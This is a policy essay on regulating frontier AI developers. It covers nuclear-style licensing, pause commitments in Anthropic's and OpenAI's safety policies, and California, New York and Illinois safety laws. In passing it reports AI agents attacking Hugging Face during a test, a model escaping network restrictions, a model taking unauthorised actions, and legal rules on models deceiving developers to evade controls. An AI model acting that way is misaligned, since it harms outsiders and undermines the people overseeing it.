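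Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each model could build its successor in 60 days, a developer could get through about six generations a year. A 90-day wait after each model would lengthen a generation to 150 days and reduce the number to two or three a year. A 30-day review before public release would not have this effect, because the developer could use the new model for research during the review.

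A practical advantage of this rule over most licensing proposals is that a regulator would not have to work out how dangerous the model was. The regulator would only have to check whether the model was significantly more capable than the last one and whether the company had used it for the forbidden research. The second check would still require access to the company's internal records.

### The argument from nuclear power

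People who favour licensing often compare AI to nuclear power. The comparison depends on four premises:

1. The activity could cause a catastrophe.
2. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.
3. Experts can assess the danger before the activity goes ahead.
4. A regulator can tell whether the assessment is good.

If all four are true, requiring permission in advance makes sense. For AI, the evidence is much better for some than for others.

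An AI catastrophe is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from tests and reasoning. No incident that the leading companies had recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accepted that worrying about losing control of AI was legitimate but complained that companies had exaggerated the danger far beyond the evidence. His complaint weakened after OpenAI found that Astra could break into well-protected software. In any case, the United States required licences for nuclear power plants before any of them had a serious accident.

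The claim about outsiders is the strongest of the four. Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to earn $2 billion from releasing a model, and the release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times the profit. But the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $500 million, and it would gain by releasing the model even if the courts worked perfectly. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but does not think it is enough to ensure safety, and this example is a good reason to agree with him.

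Assessing danger in advance is much harder for an AI model than for a reactor. A reactor's design stays largely the same between approved changes, but an AI model can become more capable after a regulator has approved it, when users give it better tools or the developer trains it further. The regulator can require a new assessment if the model stays on the developer's servers, but if the developer has published the weights, other people can change the model without telling anyone.

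Accident data are also scarce. Semafor's *View* compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and technical progress. People could learn from plane crashes because each one killed a limited number of people, but if the worst fears about AI are right, an AI accident could kill too many for this approach to be acceptable.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) groups frontier AI with nuclear power and aviation, but proposes a legal system for dealing with incidents after deployment rather than licensing. The system would be modelled on those industries' existing ones. It would be useful even to supporters of licensing, since records of smaller incidents could eventually make assessments more reliable, but it would do little about a disaster that came without warning.

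The last premise requires a regulator that understands AI. Semafor points out that the private sector has much more of the expertise on AI safety. The June shutdown is also some reason for concern, because officials demanded a fix that may not have been possible. But they were using export controls in a hurry, and a specialist agency with its own engineers might have done better.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. A regulator could hire such evaluators or rely on their reports, but it would need the legal right to see the same evidence.

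Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that developers' work can be subject to limits that outsiders can verify and audit. An inspector can check, for example, whether monitoring was switched on during a test without knowing how likely the model was to misbehave. A licence based mainly on limits like these would be more practical today than one based on a maximum probability of disaster, although complying with them would not prove that the model was safe.

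The NRC would refuse a reactor whose operator could not show that it was safe. By the same standard, if nobody can assess very capable models well enough, an AI regulator might have to refuse every model above some level of ability, an outcome that many supporters of licensing do not want. MIRI would welcome it, but Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and believes that companies can build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this. The disagreement matters more than the choice of agency, because the same licensing law could slow development slightly or stop it, depending on how much proof the regulator demands.

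### Whether refusing a licence would remove the danger

Refusing permission works for a nuclear plant because a reactor is large, expensive and fixed in one place. Software is much easier to copy, and revoking a developer's licence will not delete weights that the developer has published or that thieves have taken abroad. Licensing therefore has to come before publication and include strong security, or it will give less control than people expect.

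An American regulator cannot license Chinese companies' training runs. Amodei says that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he wants export controls and agreements with China alongside domestic rules. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed an international standards body that would apply the same tests to models from any country. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and submission could later become mandatory, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*.

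According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), Sacks argued in August 2026 that even this would make America lose the AI race to China. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for tests. He also pointed out that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve products.

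His warning is right for a review as slow as a nuclear one. Even the NRC's unusually fast review of TerraPower's construction application took 18 months, and a delay that long would use up the entire lead that Amodei estimates America has. A 30-day review would use up much less of it, but a regulator could not examine a model in that time as thoroughly as the NRC examines a reactor unless its staff had followed the model since training. This is one of the best arguments for embedding evaluators in the companies.

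### The parody of a nuclear company

A parody on an internet forum mocked the AI companies' policies by imagining a nuclear company that adopts a "responsible nuclear policy". The company is not yet sure how to run its plant safely, but promises to keep evaluating whether the plant might cause catastrophic harm. The writer later explained that the company had essentially no safety commitments in force and was willing to accept any number of deaths below 10,000.

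The joke is unfair to the more detailed policies, which require safeguards for present models, but the difference in expectations is real. Anthropic and OpenAI both published policies before working out the safeguards for the most dangerous models, whereas a nuclear company must settle such questions to the regulator's satisfaction before it can run the reactor.

One reader replied that nuclear power was a bad example because regulators had done great harm by restricting it too much. On this view, people blame a regulator for deaths from a product it approved, but hardly notice the people who die because it kept something useful off the market. Vaccines are another example. The reader thought AI needed only an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, which could still justify great caution because the costs might include human extinction. The writer withdrew the parody after deciding it was too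 confusing.

The reader's reply is a good argument against copying the NRC in every detail. Coal smoke kills people, so refusing a safe reactor can lead to deaths, and so could delaying AI that helps to cure diseases. The reply is less helpful as a rule for deciding about a particular model. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 deaths on average, while a one-in-100-million chance amounts to 80. A regulator could easily approve the model on the lower estimate and reject it on the higher one, and nobody can choose between them with much confidence.

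### Who would benefit from the rules

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai says more mildly that Anthropic's proposals serve its commercial interests as well as public policy by strengthening its credibility and position in the industry. Neely worries that a company writing its own rules will tend to set a standard it can already meet.

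Amodei replies that he tries to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. He told critics, in an exchange reported by Fortune (2026), that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

The exemptions work well for small companies, but less well for a company that is about to become a serious rival. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. Even for the smaller developer, $20 million would be little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the expense alone would probably not keep many companies out. A slow or unpredictable approval process could do more damage, because a new company may run out of money while it waits.

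A regulator could also abuse its power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off. That is a fair criticism of the November essay's emphasis, but Anthropic's June framework did propose limiting the agency's power through court approval, fast appeals, and a duty to treat equally capable models the same way. Any limit that makes it harder to block a safe model for political reasons also makes it harder to block a dangerous one.

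### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the few companies that spend the most on frontier AI, rather than individual models or uses. A company might be covered once its annual spending on AI research passes a set amount, such as $1 billion.

One reason to regulate companies rather than individual models is that thresholds based on computing power go out of date. Newer models gain some of their ability by doing more computation while they answer, so the amount used in training is a weaker guide to what they can do. Anthropic's framework addresses a related problem by allowing a capability threshold to replace the computing threshold if dangerous models become cheaper to train. Much of the danger also comes from how a company behaves, including how it protects its model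 weights and uses unreleased models. Rules for the whole company would have covered the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, whether or not OpenAI meant to release the models being tested.

This approach also exempts small companies that adapt someone else's model, and it gives regulators a stable list of companies to get to know. Its main weakness is that spending is only a rough guide to danger. A company that cheaply reproduced the most dangerous abilities of a rival's model could stay below the spending threshold.

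A law could regulate AI companies without licensing them, for example by requiring the largest developers to disclose their safety practices and protect their models. A stricter law could require something like a British nuclear site licence, whose conditions mostly concern the operator's own safety arrangements. But the Office for Nuclear Regulation can also require its consent before the operator starts up a particular plant. Without a similar power over individual models, a regulator could approve all of a company's procedures and still be unable to stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

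## What holds a company to a voluntary policy

A developer that writes its own policy can also rewrite it, and it has no licence to lose if it breaks the policy. It may still have good reasons to keep its promises, because it could lose staff, customers and investors if it breaks them. But it could also fall behind its competitors by keeping them.

### Why a company might not want to pause alone

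Suppose two AI companies are competing for a market worth $100 billion in profit (the figures here are invented). Each has a model that needs better safeguards, and can either pause to build them or continue without them. If both make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one continues, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Each company that continues also adds a risk of disaster, which lowers both companies' expected profits by $20 billion each.

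| | Company B pauses | Company B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company A pauses | A: $50 billion, B: $50 billion | A: 0, B: $60 billion |
| Company A continues | A: $60 billion, B: 0 | A: $10 billion, B: $10 billion |

A earns $10 billion more by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a collective-action problem, in which both continue and end up with $10 billion each, although they would have $50 billion each if they both paused.

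A public promise to pause can change the result if breaking it costs enough. For example, a company that breaks its promise might lose $15 billion because staff and customers leave. Continuing would then earn it $45 billion instead of $60 billion if the rival pauses, and lose it $5 billion instead of earning it $10 billion if the rival continues. Keeping the promise would be the better choice in both cases. A $5 billion loss from breaking the promise would be too small to change the result.

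A promise that depends on the rival's behaviour can also work. If A will pause if and only if B does, B has to choose between $50 billion and $10 billion. But A needs a way to check whether B has paused. If there are ten companies and each will pause only if all the others do, a single company that refuses to pause releases the other nine from their promises.

### What could make a broken promise expensive

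AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. thezvi likes this but worries that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which could lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

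Staff can also resign in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The resignation's effect is hard to judge, because *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives other reasons for a slowdown, beginning with how quickly AI had advanced since about the summer.

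Employees may be less keen on a long pause if they own shares. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, an average of about $44 million each, though holdings are probably very unequal. But people with that much money can afford to resign.

The board could enforce a policy against managers' wishes. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three seats. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' interests with the company's social mission. But all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the Trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to neutralise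 the Trust in a dispute, for example over whether to delay a model for more tests.

A board can also release a company from its promises, as Anthropic's did in February 2026 when it approved a policy without the pause commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one director defending the new version as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

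Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion. Its shareholders may want profits sooner than safety allows. At the opening ceremony, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) argues that public investors might want stronger controls, because Anthropic depends on AI agents that are difficult to supervise. It suggests rules like those of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law under which managers assess their companies' financial controls and, at many companies, independent auditors check them.

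This is plausible for failures that would hurt Anthropic's business, such as an agent that corrupts its code, but less so for a disaster that mostly harms other people, since shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Customers' incentives are similarly limited. A hospital has good reason to avoid a model that might delete its records, but much less reason to ask whether the same model could help someone make a weapon.

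Outside reviewers cannot punish a company, but they can make its failures public. For its November review of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR agreed that Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic also plans to spend at least $1 billion over five years to expand independent assessment, in a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. More reviewers would be useful, though those who depend on developers for funding may be reluctant to upset them.

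In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) does not want to rely on the industry to police itself, even if Amodei is sincere. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and argues that technologies tend to develop toward whatever makes money unless regulation changes the incentives.

### The pause that Anthropic promised and then dropped

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that sentence, which disappeared when Anthropic adopted version 3.0 in February 2026. An appendix to the present policy contains narrower promises to delay:

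| | Original policy, 2023 | Present policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic's models must do to trigger the rule | Outgrow its ability to protect them | Reach, or be about to reach, the threshold for automated research |
| What must be true of competitors | Nothing | Either none will soon have such a model, or all that have one can make a strong safety argument |
| When Anthropic can continue | When it has the required safeguards | When it can make a strong safety argument, or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
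| What happens in other cases | It still has to pause | It will "strongly consider" a delay |

The possibility of losing a lead matters only under the first of the two conditions about competitors. Under the second, Anthropic would have weaker protections than its competitors and would have to delay until its protections matched theirs.

The present policy therefore requires a delay only when Anthropic is far ahead or when every other relevant company is careful. It does not require one in a close race with at least one careless rival. That situation is probably the most dangerous of the three, and a delay would hurt Anthropic most there.

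Anthropic defends the change by pointing to the collective-action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if responsible companies paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

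We can test this argument with the two-company example. When both companies continue, each has an expected loss of $40 billion from disasters, half of it from B's model. If A pauses and B continues as before, the expected loss falls to $20 billion. A's pause makes disaster more likely only if it more than doubles the danger from B. That might happen if A's safety research had been protecting both companies, or if B became reckless once it was in the lead. Either is much more plausible if the pause lasts years rather than six weeks.

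The argument also depends on how much influence a company loses by falling behind. After the White House accord in September, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduces. Amodei is less absolute in a footnote to his November essay, where he accepts that a company that is not the leader can still pull others somewhat towards better safety practices.

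### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises, argued for dropping them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that Karnofsky considers making specific commitments a mistake and now prefers ambitious goals. Anthropic had found the old policy's results mixed. The policy led to somewhat stronger safeguards, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own policies, and influenced laws in California and New York. But it did not produce agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments acted much more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

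In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that he always expected voluntary commitments to work mainly by influencing governments, and that his earlier writing generally discussed escape clauses too. On this view, a commitment can be useful even if a company can back out of it. For instance, a government can more easily require a safeguard that several companies have already adopted.

That is a reasonable account of what Karnofsky expected, but others could reasonably have expected more. The same discussion quotes an older definition of these commitments, under which a company would delay developing or deploying AI if necessary. Anthropic's first policy also called for a pause in fairly plain language.

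thezvi thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the rule. But he still thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Someone might have joined the company, or opposed a stricter law, because of the original promise.

Announcing the change was better than keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it. But a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would hurt the company, so outsiders get very little assurance from a promise the company can drop as soon as that looks likely.

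GovAI also identifies the collective-action problem as Anthropic's main justification. It notes that the first policy contained procedural promises too, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer and updating the policy regularly, and that later versions kept them. Those promises put Anthropic at almost no competitive disadvantage, so keeping them is weak evidence that it would keep a promise that made it less competitive.

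### OpenAI's rule about competitors

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

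As written, OpenAI's rule is stricter than Anthropic's, and the difference matters most when the companies know little about their rivals. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it can confirm that a competitor has done worse, while Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that its competitors are far behind or very careful.

Requiring a company to keep its safeguards stronger than a competitor's would not necessarily stop standards from falling. If one company had very weak safeguards, a second could reduce its own to slightly above that level, and a third could then reduce its own to slightly above the second's. Both could truthfully say they were more careful than another company. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether a reduction meets it.

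### Pauses that no policy required

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026, mostly for reasons its written policy doesn't cover. It paused for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face attack, and for 11 days in September after a model escaped network restrictions. The halts in version 2 of the policy depend on what a model can do, not on incidents like these.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The framework may have required the delay, because it forbids OpenAI from releasing a Critical model without sufficient safeguards. But OpenAI's head of safety systems described problems with the model's behaviour, while the framework's thresholds are based on what a model is able to do.

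Anthropic also paused training for several weeks in the summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job. Anthropic's policy did not promise a pause after such incidents, so the company was again acting by choice.

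The companies deserve credit for these pauses, which delayed their work and probably cost them money. But their chief executives were free not to pause, and the next one to face that choice may be under more pressure from competitors. The written policies may still have helped indirectly, since they require tests and reports that make dangers harder to overlook.

### Promises that Anthropic kept, missed or changed

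Anthropic has met at least one of its goals early. In February 2026 it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who receive rewards for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, after building an automated system and comparing its results with those of bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic made this comparison itself, and it could achieve the goal without slowing the development of its models.

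In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining AI Safety Level 4 before it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, as a precaution against helping novices make biological weapons. By then its policy described in general terms the abilities that would call for level 4, but it lacked the detailed warning tests originally promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The main summary of the revisions didn't mention this change, so readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find it.

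The September 2026 promise to give outside evaluators access like an employee's is too recent to judge firmly. OpenAI quickly pledged to do the same, a good example of one company's promise influencing another. thezvi thinks both companies have done something valuable but have not provided the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect commercial secrets. An employee can see those secrets under a confidentiality agreement, but an evaluator's purpose is to tell the public what he found.

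### The threshold that Anthropic reached in November

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the Swedish news summary *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report almost certainly referred to the threshold for automated research.

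Anthropic had disclosed this on 10 November in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes this passage and traces how it changed. The first version, filed on 26 October, warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

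Anthropic's newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing all its researchers, so the company relied on the threshold's other test, an observed or expected doubling in the speed of AI progress. Waiting for proof would have been less useful, because testing a finished model measures the results of research already done.

The August Risk Report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, an outside reviewer, calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the prospectus change, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

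The definition's baseline had also changed, from the progress of 2018 to 2024 in February to the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen without much help from AI by July. Anthropic attributed the faster progress of 2025 mainly to causes other than AI, so the new baseline was probably harder to beat. There is good reason to prefer it, because the threshold is meant to measure automation. But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have crossed the old threshold earlier, and its forecasts of future models are among the material it kept METR from publishing.

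Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and records of all critical AI development. AI systems would search these records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The policy also promises reports on this work, with outside review. It includes stronger measures, such as security that could resist very well-funded attackers, only as recommendations for the whole industry.

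On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. According to ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish had already promised a report on how fast the company was progressing and where it stood against the policy. A prospectus is an unusual place for the public to learn about a safety threshold, but companies have strong legal reasons to be accurate in one.

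### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the decision was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and was not prompted by a security incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. According to Mathur, it has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

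Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. It had earlier kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and Amodei wrote in October that this had probably erased a large part of the company's several-month lead.

The dates suggest that the threshold did not cause the training delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic disclosed its decision about the threshold two weeks later.

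The appendix on competitors probably did not require the delay either. It could have applied if Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival would soon have a similar model, but Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It could also have applied if every competitor with such a model could make a strong safety argument, which Anthropic has not claimed. Amodei's essay presents its measures as voluntary steps towards the legislation he wants.

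The blog Tech Trenches is unimpressed by Anthropic's claimed delay because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. The blog accepts that some delay probably happened, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. METR's embedded team could make the dates easier to believe if Anthropic let it check and publish them.

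The delay does not seem to have alarmed investors. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. The company was joining a major stock index, so index funds had to buy its shares that day.

### Promises made to the White House

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

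The accord has an advantage over separate company policies because six competitors agreed to it together, so none had to go first. In the two-company example, this is like promising to choose the outcome where both earn $50 billion. But each company would still gain by quietly breaking the promise, and the accord adds no legal penalty. It also covers only American companies.

An external auditor could make cheating harder to hide. How much this helps will depend on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may publish, and what standard companies must meet. If each company designs its own controls, an auditor may confirm that a company follows them without asking whether they are strong enough. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would go further than the accord.

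Under the government's voluntary 30-day review, officials can examine a model themselves before its release. This is more independent than an assessment a developer pays for, but the testing framework is confidential, so the public cannot tell what officials would consider a failure. Like a licence required only for release, the review would also come too late to prevent harm during training or internal use.

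The developer can decline the review, but that might be unwise. The government forced Anthropic to shut down two models in June, so a company may prefer to hear officials' objections before a release, while it can still fix the problem without cutting off its customers.

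## Laws that make developers write and follow safety policies

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety rules. New York will have a similar power from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028. The European Union also has a law for the most capable models. None of these laws requires a developer to get a safety regulator's approval before training or releasing a model.

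A law on safety policies can require a developer to do up to four things: publish a policy, follow it, have an independent auditor check that it does, and meet a safety standard set by someone else. If a law made restaurants publish and follow their own hygiene rules, a restaurant that promised to clean its fridge once a year would comply by doing so, and an honest auditor would confirm this. Only an outside standard, such as a maximum temperature for stored meat, would stop the restaurant from writing bad rules.

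The American laws in the table are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and two 2026 California laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

| Law | Publish a policy | Follow it | Have an audit | Meet an outside standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| RAISE Act | From 2027 | From 2027 | No | No |
| SB 315 | From 2028 | From 2028 | Every year from 2028 | No |
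| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | No |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A summary, where necessary | Yes, for companies that sign the Code | Outside evaluation in most cases, under the Code | Yes, in broad terms |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could therefore train the most capable model in the world without having to write a safety framework.

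A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer decides what to promise on each subject. For example, it must describe how it sets its thresholds, but it can set them anywhere and need not promise to pause at any of them.

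The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company might therefore loosen a rule, release a model the next day, and tell the public four weeks later. A prosecutor could argue that the published version was still binding, but the law doesn't settle this.

With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. It can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details if it explains the removals as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. It must send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

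These duties concern catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step with a model's help seems to fall outside this definition, however much harm it causes.

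Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. Most incidents on the law's list involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could have required a report to the state only under the exception, because nobody is known to have died and the damage was well below $1 billion. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the attack showed a higher risk of catastrophe. A law meant to warn the government about new dangers should probably cover such an incident more clearly.

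SB 53 was stricter in earlier drafts. One version, which a California State Assembly committee analysed in 2025, would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Late changes listed by the California Legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, limited some incident categories to those that cause actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

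Those protections still cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Without an audit, the state may depend heavily on these employees to learn that a company has violated its framework.

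### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies SB 53's ten subjects and most of its definitions. It requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and gives them only 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one has happened.

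New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that will receive the reports and can write rules to implement the act. The office could require more information about incidents, or more reporting generally, without a new law. This power may be more useful than the words "in detail", because officials can respond if every company publishes the same vague paragraph. But the act does not expressly let the office set a maximum level of risk.

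New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the office cannot refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The statement mainly gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Illinois will require a similar statement from January 2027.

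New York weakened its RAISE Act before it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 also banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text omits that ban, which set an outside standard, though a vague one.

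Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind on 6 July 2026, and the first to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to write and follow a framework starts in January 2028, together with the audits. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how an audit will work:

1. The developer hires an auditor with expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
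2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer can make it read them on the premises and forbid copying.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

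The auditor checks whether the company complied with the section of the act that contains the framework duty, including whether it followed its own framework. The auditor does not check whether the framework keeps the public safe. If a framework allowed the release of any model with less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the company could pass the audit by showing that it had measured the chance carefully and found it to be 9%.

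The attorney general can ask for the auditor's report, but the text lets the developer redact that copy too. Illinois officials may therefore have to rely on a report from which the company has removed the most sensitive evidence, whereas a resident nuclear inspector can read the plant's own records.

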